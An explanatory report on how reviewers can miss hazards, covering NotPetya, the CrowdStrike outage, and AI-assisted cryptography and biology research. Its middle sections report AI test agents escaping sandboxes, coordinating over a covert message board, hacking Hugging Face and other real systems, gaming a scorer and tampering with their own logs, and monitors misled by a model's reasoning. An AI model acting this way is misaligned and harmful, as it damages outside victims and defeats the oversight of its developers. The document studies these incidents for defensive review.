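NotPetya also hit victims further from Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its surgery, radiology and cardiology computer systems for about a week. It later alleged in a lawsuit that the malware had come through a permanent network link to Nuance, a dictation software supplier that was also hit. A reviewer at the hospital could have listed every supplier and still missed the danger without checking what each supplier was connected to.

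Maersk put its loss at $250–300 million, and the delivery company FedEx, which owned the Dutch carrier TNT Express, put its own at about $400 million. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in 2020, it said that just three victims had together lost nearly $1 billion: Heritage Valley, TNT Express and a large US drug maker. In 2018 the White House had put the worldwide damage in the billions of dollars, and a former official gave Greenberg a figure of more than $10 billion. These totals are rough, and even for one company, the drug maker Merck, the figures range from about $545 million in lost sales and extra costs reported for 2017 to an insurance claim of $1.4 billion.

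Researchers disagree about whether Russia intended the foreign damage. Some security analysts think the attackers wanted to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine. But NotPetya also infected Russian firms, including the state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that its makers could not control its spread. Anyone approving the operation could have used M.E.Doc's customer list to predict some spread, but could hardly have foreseen that the malware would reach a hospital in Pennsylvania.

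### A defence that disabled the computers it protected

Falcon, a program from the US security company CrowdStrike, watches computers for signs of an attack. It runs partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, because malware can hide from programs that run elsewhere. A fault in an ordinary program usually closes that program, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

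CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of new detection rules. The company traced the outage, in its root cause analysis of August 2024, to a type of rule it had introduced that February. Rules of this type had 21 inputs, but the part of Falcon that supplied them provided only 20. Early rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that needed the missing input. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

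The company's automatic checker passed the file because it also assumed that 21 inputs would be available. Earlier rules had worked for months, so staff trusted the new one more than they should have. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all its customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

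Careful customers had little protection. They could delay new versions of Falcon and let other companies find the faults first, but that setting did not cover the small rule files. Asking which changes can reach a machine without the owner's approval reveals more than asking only whether the company tested new versions, which would have missed this gap.

Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionate because airlines, banks and hospitals relied heavily on Falcon. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has warned of the same kind of *shared dependency* on AI suppliers. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could scan, though CrowdStrike disputed their conclusions.

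There is no official worldwide total for the losses. Delta Air Lines said in a filing to US regulators that it cancelled about 7,000 flights, lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million on fuel, for a net cost of $500 million. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

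Delta took days longer to recover than its competitors. Its software for assigning crews could not keep up with the number of changes after the shutdown, so passengers were still stranded after most of the computers were working again. CrowdStrike could not have found that weakness by testing its own product, but Delta could have found it by simulating the loss of many computers at once, whatever the cause.

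### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Testers who measure whether AI models can attack computers also depend on a boundary. They give the model practice targets in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which requires a model to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a *flag*. The models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

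OpenAI's staff had tested the sandbox and assumed that it kept the agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. To measure the models' full abilities, they left off many of the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. They also did not run their usual monitors of the models' *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes had a link to an internal service that supplied software packages, which it could download from the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get onto the internet. They also used the service to leave notes for one another, so agents with separate tasks began to share discoveries and divide up work.

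The agents then entered Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On the way, they broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into an account at another service. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

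Two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the events of 7–13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they identified 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents already knew how to produce a flag for any task without solving it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their flags as legitimate, and they also tampered with the logs of their own actions. None of this was necessary, because OpenAI's version of the test, unlike the public version, did not check how a model had found the flag.

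Impossible tasks were a major cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products permit. The agents tried increasingly risky approaches, where a person stuck on an unsolvable exercise would probably give up or ask for help.

Messages from other agents weakened some agents' restraint. One agent paused because it reasoned that an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO", as if that were permission. Reviewing one agent in isolation would therefore not have shown how it would behave on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

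#### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before July. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI admits that the people leading that response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The agents re-established the board within days.

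OpenAI still did not know that its models had attacked anyone. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led investigators to the agents. They linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, about nine days after the main break-in began.

The incident was a surprise for two reasons. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for a message board linking hundreds of test agents. Then, once the first signs appeared, different teams had different pieces of the evidence, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests had all of it.

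OpenAI later found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This finding may be too favourable, because OpenAI's investigators had improved their monitoring using what they learned from the incident. In a separate test, the instructions and software around OpenAI's public products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had these safeguards but had not applied them to its tests.

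### A safeguard that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts. To work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, it first tried leading commercial models. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

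The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They reconstructed the timeline and identified the stolen credentials in hours, rather than the days they would normally expect. Running the model themselves also kept those credentials inside the company.

The blocked requests did little harm because Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A hospital or small company without these might have lost crucial days. Blocking such requests was a sensible rule, since the same commands could help someone carry out an attack, and Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against the safeguards. It advised choosing and checking a model before an emergency. A reviewer can test whether the planned model will analyse attack logs by giving it a harmless sample. Providers could run similar tests to measure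 how often their safeguards block legitimate responders.

At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, or whether the attack was deliberate. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, found that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Whether or not the attack was deliberate, the people clearing up had to replace the credentials, rebuild servers and report the intrusion to the police.

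### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins at real organisations, involving six of the runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review.

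The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a flag. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, and neither company knew. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions either, so only the search of old transcripts revealed them.

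The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, but it is weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents that left different traces.

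| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed |
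| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the public repository from which most users of the programming language Python install software. PyPI's security systems removed it in under an hour. One of the 15 systems that installed it was a scanner at a security company, which routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database. The company became a victim because of its routine scanning, not because Mythos 5 chose it, so a list of intended targets would not have shown this path.

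### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, meaning the fault lay mainly in the test setup rather than the models' conduct. The models had received false information, and their written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as part of the simulation. If that is right, fixing the connection would solve most of the problem.

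In September Anthropic revised this view and identified *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. It also acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The evidence for the change came mostly from *resampling*, in which researchers returned to a point in the transcript, changed what the model could see, and let it continue. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it was honestly mistaken about whether the network was real, stronger signs that it was real should have stopped the attack. These signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

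The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about being mid-task led it to the wrong conclusion. Early in the original run, it had written that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then treated the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

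The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped once it realised that it had reached a real system. In July, Anthropic had seen this as a hopeful sign that newer models behaved better. But when researchers reran that part of the transcript, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

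Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. In one that Anthropic has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was a simulation, and the newer models took such actions only after stating that it was, so these figures do not directly measure what the models would do on a real network.

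Anthropic had one faint sign beforehand, from comparing two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A reviewer who saw only the test scores would probably also have approved the release.

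A monitor could also make the same mistake as the model. An automatic monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the network was simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. In this incident, the model's actions were better evidence than its explanation of them, whereas OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought would have exposed its agents early. A reviewer should check that an alarm still works without the model's reasoning.

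Anthropic says that in each run one model worked alone on its assigned task. The company found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack a computer. In OpenAI's incidents, by contrast, agents worked together and altered their logs. Anthropic made this assessment itself, however, and has studied the fourth incident in less depth than the others. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to employees and transcripts.

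Better isolation would have prevented all four incidents but would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Meta has also said that its models broke into real systems during tests. Before a test, staff can try to connect to outside systems from the model's machine and tell the model exactly which systems are in scope. They also need to consider what the model will do if the isolation fails and its task is impossible, since both were true in the worst of these cases.

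### Weaknesses in the cryptography everyone uses

A test can affect outsiders even when the model never leaves its sandbox, because it may produce dangerous knowledge. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing what unreleased models could do.

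The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, whereas one company introduced the CrowdStrike fault and could withdraw it. Banks, hospitals and messaging services rely on the same few mathematical methods, and everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it. The companies have not published the details. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common methods for exchanging keys and signing data (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

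The two companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and British officials agreed. The findings do not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which rests on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

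A future attack can still harm people now, because spies can store encrypted messages and decrypt them later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting them. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to change the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. There is a problem if

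x + y > z

Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for 20 years and the clinic needs three years to change its encryption. Records it sends just before the change must stay private until year 23. If an attack becomes possible in year 15, those records are exposed for eight years, even though the clinic changed its encryption 12 years before the attack. The patients had no part in the original test and cannot withdraw what the clinic has already sent. AI research has made z, the number of years until an attack becomes possible, harder to estimate, so a reviewer should try several values and begin with the data that must stay private longest.

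#### Whether to slow the research

The disclosure led to a dispute about whether such research should continue. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Barrett (2026) noted on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputed such reports.

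According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. That fear is reasonable because an attacker could use a stolen method immediately, while the defenders' repairs will take years. OpenAI's own test agents had also read hundreds of the company's stored secrets that summer, which is a reason to doubt that a laboratory can keep its most dangerous findings safe.

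*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Shafi Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, points out that people trust a cryptographic method because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it. A mathematical discovery may not stay within one country or a few laboratories, so if the leading companies stop looking, others may find the same weakness and tell no one. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on it.

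Which side is right depends largely on how far the companies are ahead of their rivals. A pause gives defenders time to replace the old methods and leaves less for a thief to steal if rivals are many years behind, but it mostly delays the warning if they are only months behind. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a short period, which is some evidence that others could soon do the same. The companies' response falls between the two positions. They have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and added safeguards against their models helping with new attacks, but their statement does not announce a pause.

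Organisations that use cryptography can act before the dispute ends by listing where they use the older methods, including in suppliers' equipment and software, and finding out how quickly they could replace each one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this ability to change methods as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. The same ability would help if researchers later found a weakness in the new standards.

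## Finding unforeseen hazards in AI-assisted biology

Biologists use AI to design proteins and whole genomes, plan experiments and program laboratory robots. Reviewers of this work have to judge what a new protein or organism might do before anyone has made it. This is hard because the effects depend on living systems that scientists only partly understand, and because some biological harms can spread on their own. Once a virus has begun to spread between hosts, nobody can withdraw it the way CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes.

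When something can spread, a small error in a prediction can make a large difference. Epidemiologists use the *reproduction number*, R, for the average number of new infections that each case causes. If R stays below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case leads to an average of

1/(1 − R)

cases in all before it dies out. At an R of 0.9, that is ten cases. At an R of 1.1, the simplest epidemic model predicts that an outbreak that takes hold will infect about 18% of the population. A reviewer who estimated 0.9 when the true value was 1.1 would be nearly right about the virus and badly wrong about the harm.

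A virus's behaviour also depends on how its genes work together. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, Kovac explains that a whole genome is much harder to design than a single gene because one mutation can disrupt the rest and leave the virus unable to function. These interactions also make harm hard to predict, since checking each part separately does not show what the whole virus will do in an animal.

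A reviewer can look for hazards in useful research that may produce a dangerous result, in beneficial tools that someone could misuse, and in defences that detect only known threats. Each has a well-documented example.

### A pest-control project that produced a deadly virus

Two Australian researchers, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, altered mousepox, a virus that infects mice, to make a contraceptive vaccine for controlling wild mice. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the result in *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. The altered virus unexpectedly shut down an essential part of the immune response, and all ten mice in the experimental group died. More than 60% of the mice already vaccinated against mousepox also died.

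The deaths among the vaccinated mice should worry a reviewer most, because vaccination is the natural fallback if an experimental virus turns out worse than planned. Here the same change that made the virus deadlier also made vaccination less protective.

Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the researchers had to decide whether to publish. They thought it better to make the information public than to suppress it. The head of their research agency consulted the Australian government, which had no objection because the work did not violate the treaty banning biological weapons. The paper appeared in the Journal of Virology in February 2001 and drew far more attention after that autumn's anthrax attacks in the United States.

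According to the Federation of American Scientists, Jackson later pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. A literature search for signs of danger, rather than for ways to improve the vaccine, might have found them. That search would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because a reviewer would have had to connect findings about a different virus with a project on pest control. Still, it takes little time to ask whether a similar change has ever made a related organism more dangerous, and AI systems that can read thousands of papers make the question easier to answer.

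AI also lets researchers try more designs, which makes it more likely that at least one will have an unforeseen hazard. Suppose that one altered organism in 10,000 has a dangerous property that nobody thought to test for. A laboratory that makes 100 altered organisms has about a 1% chance of producing at least one with such a property, while a whole research field that makes 10,000 has about a 63% chance. The rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a review that is adequate for one experiment may not be adequate for a programme that runs thousands.

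### A drug-discovery tool that could design poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, uses AI to search for new medicines. After conference organisers asked it to give a talk on how such technology could be misused, its researchers tried using their own molecule-designing software to design harmful molecules. Tech Brew (2022) reported that the software was producing deadly designs in under six hours.

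*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the exercise, which concerned chemical rather than biological weapons. The researchers ran it on a computer and did not make the molecules. A design can fail because the predicted effect is wrong, or because nobody can obtain the ingredients or carry out the synthesis. The exercise showed that a company could own a tool for years without noticing that the knowledge it used to avoid toxic molecules could also help someone find them. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) described the paper as a "wake-up call" for the industry.

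Unlike the mousepox result, this hazard could be found without a new experiment. Someone only had to ask what would happen if a user wanted the opposite of what the developers wanted. A reviewer can ask this about every tool in a project, preferably with help from someone who did not build the tool. A written answer is usually enough, and running the tool to confirm it creates dangerous designs that the company then has to protect or destroy.

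In 2022 it took a specialist to operate such software, but that protection is now weaker. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can handle the first steps of using specialised biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. The paper recommends testing how well agents can go on to produce designs. Reviewers should therefore check whether an agent can use a design tool before approving it on the assumption that only experts can.

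### Screening that recognised only familiar threats

Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies check each order with software that looks for similarities to known dangerous sequences. The check is valuable because it happens when a computer design is about to become physical material. But AI can redesign a protein so that its genetic code looks unfamiliar, and the redesigned protein may still work.

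In October 2023, Microsoft scientists Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, working with the protein designer David Baker, tested this weakness while preparing for a workshop on AI safety. They generated alternative codes for a known toxin and submitted them to four DNA companies. Nearly all the codes passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised the team not to distribute its paper.

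The team spent the next two years measuring and repairing the weakness, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins the team had generated on a computer. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz) describes how researchers from several sectors worked together on the repair. They fixed the weakness quietly before telling the public, much as software companies do with security flaws.

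The repair greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein, but a small fraction still escaped, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The remaining danger is uncertain because the study measured whether software could detect the variants, not whether the proteins would work. For example, if 1% of 75,000 variants escaped detection, 750 designs would get through, but many or all of them might be harmless.

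Better matching also cannot solve the whole problem. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that predicting which newly created proteins will be dangerous, including those made inadvertently, is a significant challenge for the future. A screening tool that looks for similarities to known threats has nothing to compare such a protein with. Checking the customer would not reveal the danger either, because the laboratory ordering the protein may have a good purpose and no idea of the risk.

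Some designs bypass DNA suppliers' screening because laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a 2023 US executive order encouraged makers of these machines to screen their customers, as part of an effort to build several layers of control. A reviewer therefore needs to know where a project will get its DNA, as well as whether its usual supplier screens orders.

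### What AI can now design

Researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute first reported in 2025 that AI could design complete virus genomes, and *Science* published the work in August 2026. The viruses were *bacteriophages*, or phages, which infect bacteria rather than people, animals or plants. The team generated thousands of candidates, selected nearly 300 and built 285, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Sixteen, or about 6%, could reproduce and kill bacteria.

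Some of the 16 phages killed bacteria better than the natural phage the researchers had used as a template, and a mixture of them worked on bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. Such phages could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medicine breakthrough* (November 2026) reported that scientists said they had used AI-designed viruses for the first time to treat a patient with a life-threatening bacterial infection.

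The novelty of these genomes is disputed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a blog post by a writer with a background in phage research, compares the model to one that has studied many copies of a famous poem and, given the opening line, produces a slightly altered version. The writer still wants this kind of research to stop before it goes further. If the genomes are close to known ones, biologists can predict their behaviour more easily and screening software has known sequences to match them against. But similarity is only limited reassurance, since the mousepox virus was also an altered version of a known virus.

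The developers trained their models without data on viruses that can infect and kill people. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised this safeguard but warned that further training could partly undo it. Kovac quotes them as saying it is an open question how easy this would be. They want the law to require DNA companies to screen orders, which many now do voluntarily.

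General-purpose models are also learning to design biological molecules. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's models could bind to five different targets. Binding means attaching to another molecule, which is how many drugs begin to work. The success rate was 11%, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Binding in a laboratory test is also weak evidence of what a protein will do in a body.

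A reviewer who examines only specialised biology software could now overlook a chatbot or coding agent with similar abilities. Developers already take the possibility of such abilities seriously. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI placed all three models in that family, including the cheapest, in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards accordingly.

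### How much AI helps beginners in the laboratory

A person may know what to make without being able to make it. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from AI *uplift*, and they measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The largest uplift study in a real laboratory took place in summer 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

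In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that used harmless materials and together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

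Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but chance could plausibly explain that gap. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a movement that is hard to describe in words.

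These results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering participants, having no effect or helping them substantially.

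#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed one of the tasks using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The original count had made a lack of manual skill seem to be the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 finished the task.

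This raises the estimated success rate for the manual work from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because people who choose well may also be better at the manual work. But bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and expect more uplift in future trials.

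Beginners gain much more from AI when they work on a computer than in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks that required no laboratory, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites this result as evidence that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. However, in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where half of the participants came from biological subjects, earlier experience of biology did not significantly change how much AI helped people to grow cells.

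Developers' own tests do not yet fill the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a dangerous project on paper with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Beam provided less help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is now running laboratory trials for more capable models. Such comparisons can also miss gradual increases in risk. If every developer shows only that its model is about as helpful as one already available, each release can pass while the total help available to a beginner keeps growing.

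### The case for lower concern

Several practical obstacles stand between a dangerous design and actual harm. Most designs fail, as 94% of the phage genomes and about 89% of OpenAI's proteins did. A person also has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out the laboratory work and, for a deliberate attack, deliver the result to its victims. About 94% of the novices in the 2025 trial failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find suppliers or combine the tasks into one project. On this evidence, a chatbot that answers questions well is not enough to enable a beginner to make a biological weapon.

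This is less reassuring if AI weakens several obstacles rather than one. Suppose a project has four independent stages and a person has a one-in-ten chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. Doubling the chance at one stage raises this to 2 in 10,000, but doubling it at every stage raises it to 16 in 10,000. A test of any single stage would miss most of that combined effect. The numbers are invented, but a reviewer can use the same reasoning to ask how many stages a new system would make easier.

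Some biologists think the field already relies too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words. Students acquire it every year, so the need for it can delay a determined person but not stop them. The trial partly supports this view, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult.

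The obstacles also do little to prevent accidents in professional laboratories. Jackson and Ramshaw had the skill, materials and equipment, and they were not trying to make anything dangerous. If a hazard can spread by itself, an accidental release could take the place of deliberate delivery. Evidence that novices usually fail is useful for judging the risk of misuse, but reviewers should give it almost no weight when considering what an expert team might create by mistake.

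### What automated laboratories change

Laboratory robots can measure and mix liquids in place of a trained person, and AI agents can write their instructions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, includes a task that requires the agent to program one of these robots. A scoring program checks whether the code runs and whether the planned steps are correct. Across the benchmark, agents matched or outperformed the human experts who took the same tests.

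Robots reduce the skill a person needs, and newer models give less bad advice, so the two changes together could matter more than either alone. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply once people connect language models to tools that automate laboratory work. But even with a correct program, a robot needs the right materials, and someone has to set it up, maintain it and notice when cells look unhealthy.

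Automation also creates a place to apply controls. A company that runs experiments for remote customers can check who they are, inspect each request and keep a record of what its machines did. A private laboratory may run a robot without any of these checks. Reviewers of an automated system should therefore find out who can submit work, whether anyone examines the purpose of a whole series of experiments, and who can stop the system.

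A fully automated design cycle could also create a hazard by accident. A model proposes designs, robots test them, and the model uses the results to propose better ones. The robots measure only what someone programmed them to measure. If the goal is a protein that binds more strongly, the system may never test whether the protein is also toxic, and it could produce many improved versions before a person looks at the results. Jackson and Ramshaw noticed the danger because their mice died. A reviewer can ask which harmful properties the cycle would detect, and require a person to approve any move from isolated molecules to something that can reproduce.

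### Mirror bacteria, a hazard identified in advance

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating *mirror bacteria*, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things normally build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that such bacteria could pose an extraordinary threat.

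Immune systems recognise many invaders through molecules whose shapes fit together. A mirror molecule may not fit, much as a left-hand glove does not fit a right hand, so mirror bacteria could resist many of the body's defences. Two of the scientists, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that someone could build such bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that the danger could extend to whole ecosystems.

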